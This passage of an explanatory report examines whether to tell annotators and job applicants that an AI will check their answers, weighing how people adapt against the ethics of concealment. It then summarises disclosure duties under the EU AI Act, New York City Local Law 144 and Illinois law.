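The table applies this to the example and adds a case where people do adapt.

| | No AI checker | AI checker, nobody adapts | AI checker, people adapt |
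|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer questions correct | 85% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Careless answers (c) | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Labels for the analytical reply | 64% | 69% | 74% |
| Careful labels for the analytical reply | 70% | 70% | 75% |

In the last column, about half of the 10-point difference from the first column comes from greater care and half from adaptation.

The formula assumes that people are equally careless on both kinds of question and that careless choices split evenly. Hurried labellers may pick the longer reply instead, so the longer reply should be the wrong one in some of the known-answer pairs. Paying both groups the same bonus for getting known answers right is simpler, and should make them about equally careful from the start.

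### Not telling people about the AI reader

The easiest remedy is to conceal that an AI will read the answers. People can't adapt to a reader they don't know about, so concealment keeps them from padding their reasons or emphasizing their logic, whatever they would have guessed about the AI. The case for it is strongest when nothing depends on the answer, as when a program sorts anonymous survey comments by topic.

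The practical objection to staying silent is that people suspect an algorithm anyway. Applicants who played Equalture's hiring games guessed 4.69 on average, on a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm). A company that doesn't mention the AI may therefore get answers adapted to an imagined program, and because people imagine different programs, it can't tell which way the answers have shifted.

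Hiding the AI reader also raises an ethical objection. People decide what to write partly by who will read it, and a hidden reader takes that decision away from them. The service members who described their symptoms to a virtual interviewer did so after an assurance about who would see the recordings. Labellers also can't dispute a mistaken flag from a program they don't know about. If workers find out, they will have good reason to doubt the company the next time it says no AI is checking, which would ruin the comparison group.

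That comparison doesn't require deception, because researchers can truthfully tell one group that an AI will check its work and the other that none will.

### What disclosure laws require

Several laws now limit concealment, mainly in employment. The table gives their position in December 2026.

| Law | Applies | Whom it covers | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Since 2 August 2026 | People who interact directly with an AI | Only if they talk to the AI, as in an interview |
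| EU AI Act, Article 26 | From 2 December 2027 | People subject to decisions that a high-risk AI makes or assists | Probably, if the AI scores or removes them |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since 5 July 2023 | Job candidates, and employees up for promotion | Unclear for contractors; routine label checks fall outside |
| Illinois Public Act 103-0804 | Since 1 January 2026 | Employees and job applicants | Unclear for contractors |

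Article 50 requires an AI interviewer to identify itself, but it does not cover a program that silently scores the transcript. In guidelines dated 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) excludes back-end systems that support decisions and the transcription of customer calls for behavioural analysis. The guidelines also exempt systems built and used only for scientific research, giving the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. The exemption ends once the same system is used for another purpose.

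The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the text of two duties that cover silent scoring. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Anyone who uses such a system to make or assist decisions about people, in areas such as employment and education, must tell those people. The second duty matters more for freelance annotators, who may not count as workers. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

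Whether annotators are included depends on what counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, gives several examples. One is a program that scores job applicants' written or spoken answers, which would fit an AI interview for annotation work. Another is a tutoring platform that rates self-employed tutors and automatically suspends those who score below 4 out of 5 for three weeks in a row. None of the examples mentions annotators, but a platform that scores and suspends them works in much the same way.

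A parcel-tracking system that spots labelling mistakes and tells only the employee in charge falls outside the category, because it supports the work without evaluating anyone. Similarly, a program that flags a faulty label for someone to fix might escape the rules, but one that counts each annotator's flags and prompts the removal of annotators probably would not. In *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker interprets the draft as covering freelancers and contractors whatever their contract. It also says that companies outside the EU are covered if the AI's output is used there, so an American platform with annotators in Spain could not assume that it is exempt.

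New York City's law is older and narrower. Mayuga, the commissioner whose department enforces it, told the city council that employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and that they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), employers must give at least ten business days' notice, and the law protects city residents. The notice must also name the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Most employers may feel little pressure to comply. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

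The Illinois law covers more decisions. Employers must notify employees when they use AI in recruitment, promotion, discipline, discharge or the terms of employment, among other things, as Workforce Bulletin explains. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that rules proposed in May would have made employers explain how they use the technology and what kinds of data it uses. The law firm Seyfarth reports in *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) that the state withdrew the proposal within weeks. The duty to notify remains in force, but employers don't know exactly what a notice must contain.

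An employer can meet its duty to inform under Article 26 by telling people that they are subject to an AI system, without explaining what the system rewards. Participants in the experiments by Goergen and colleagues had about that much information, and they relied on lay beliefs about what the AI would reward. An employer that gives only this notice may therefore cause the distortion it wants to avoid, and nothing in Article 26 stops it from adding the criteria.
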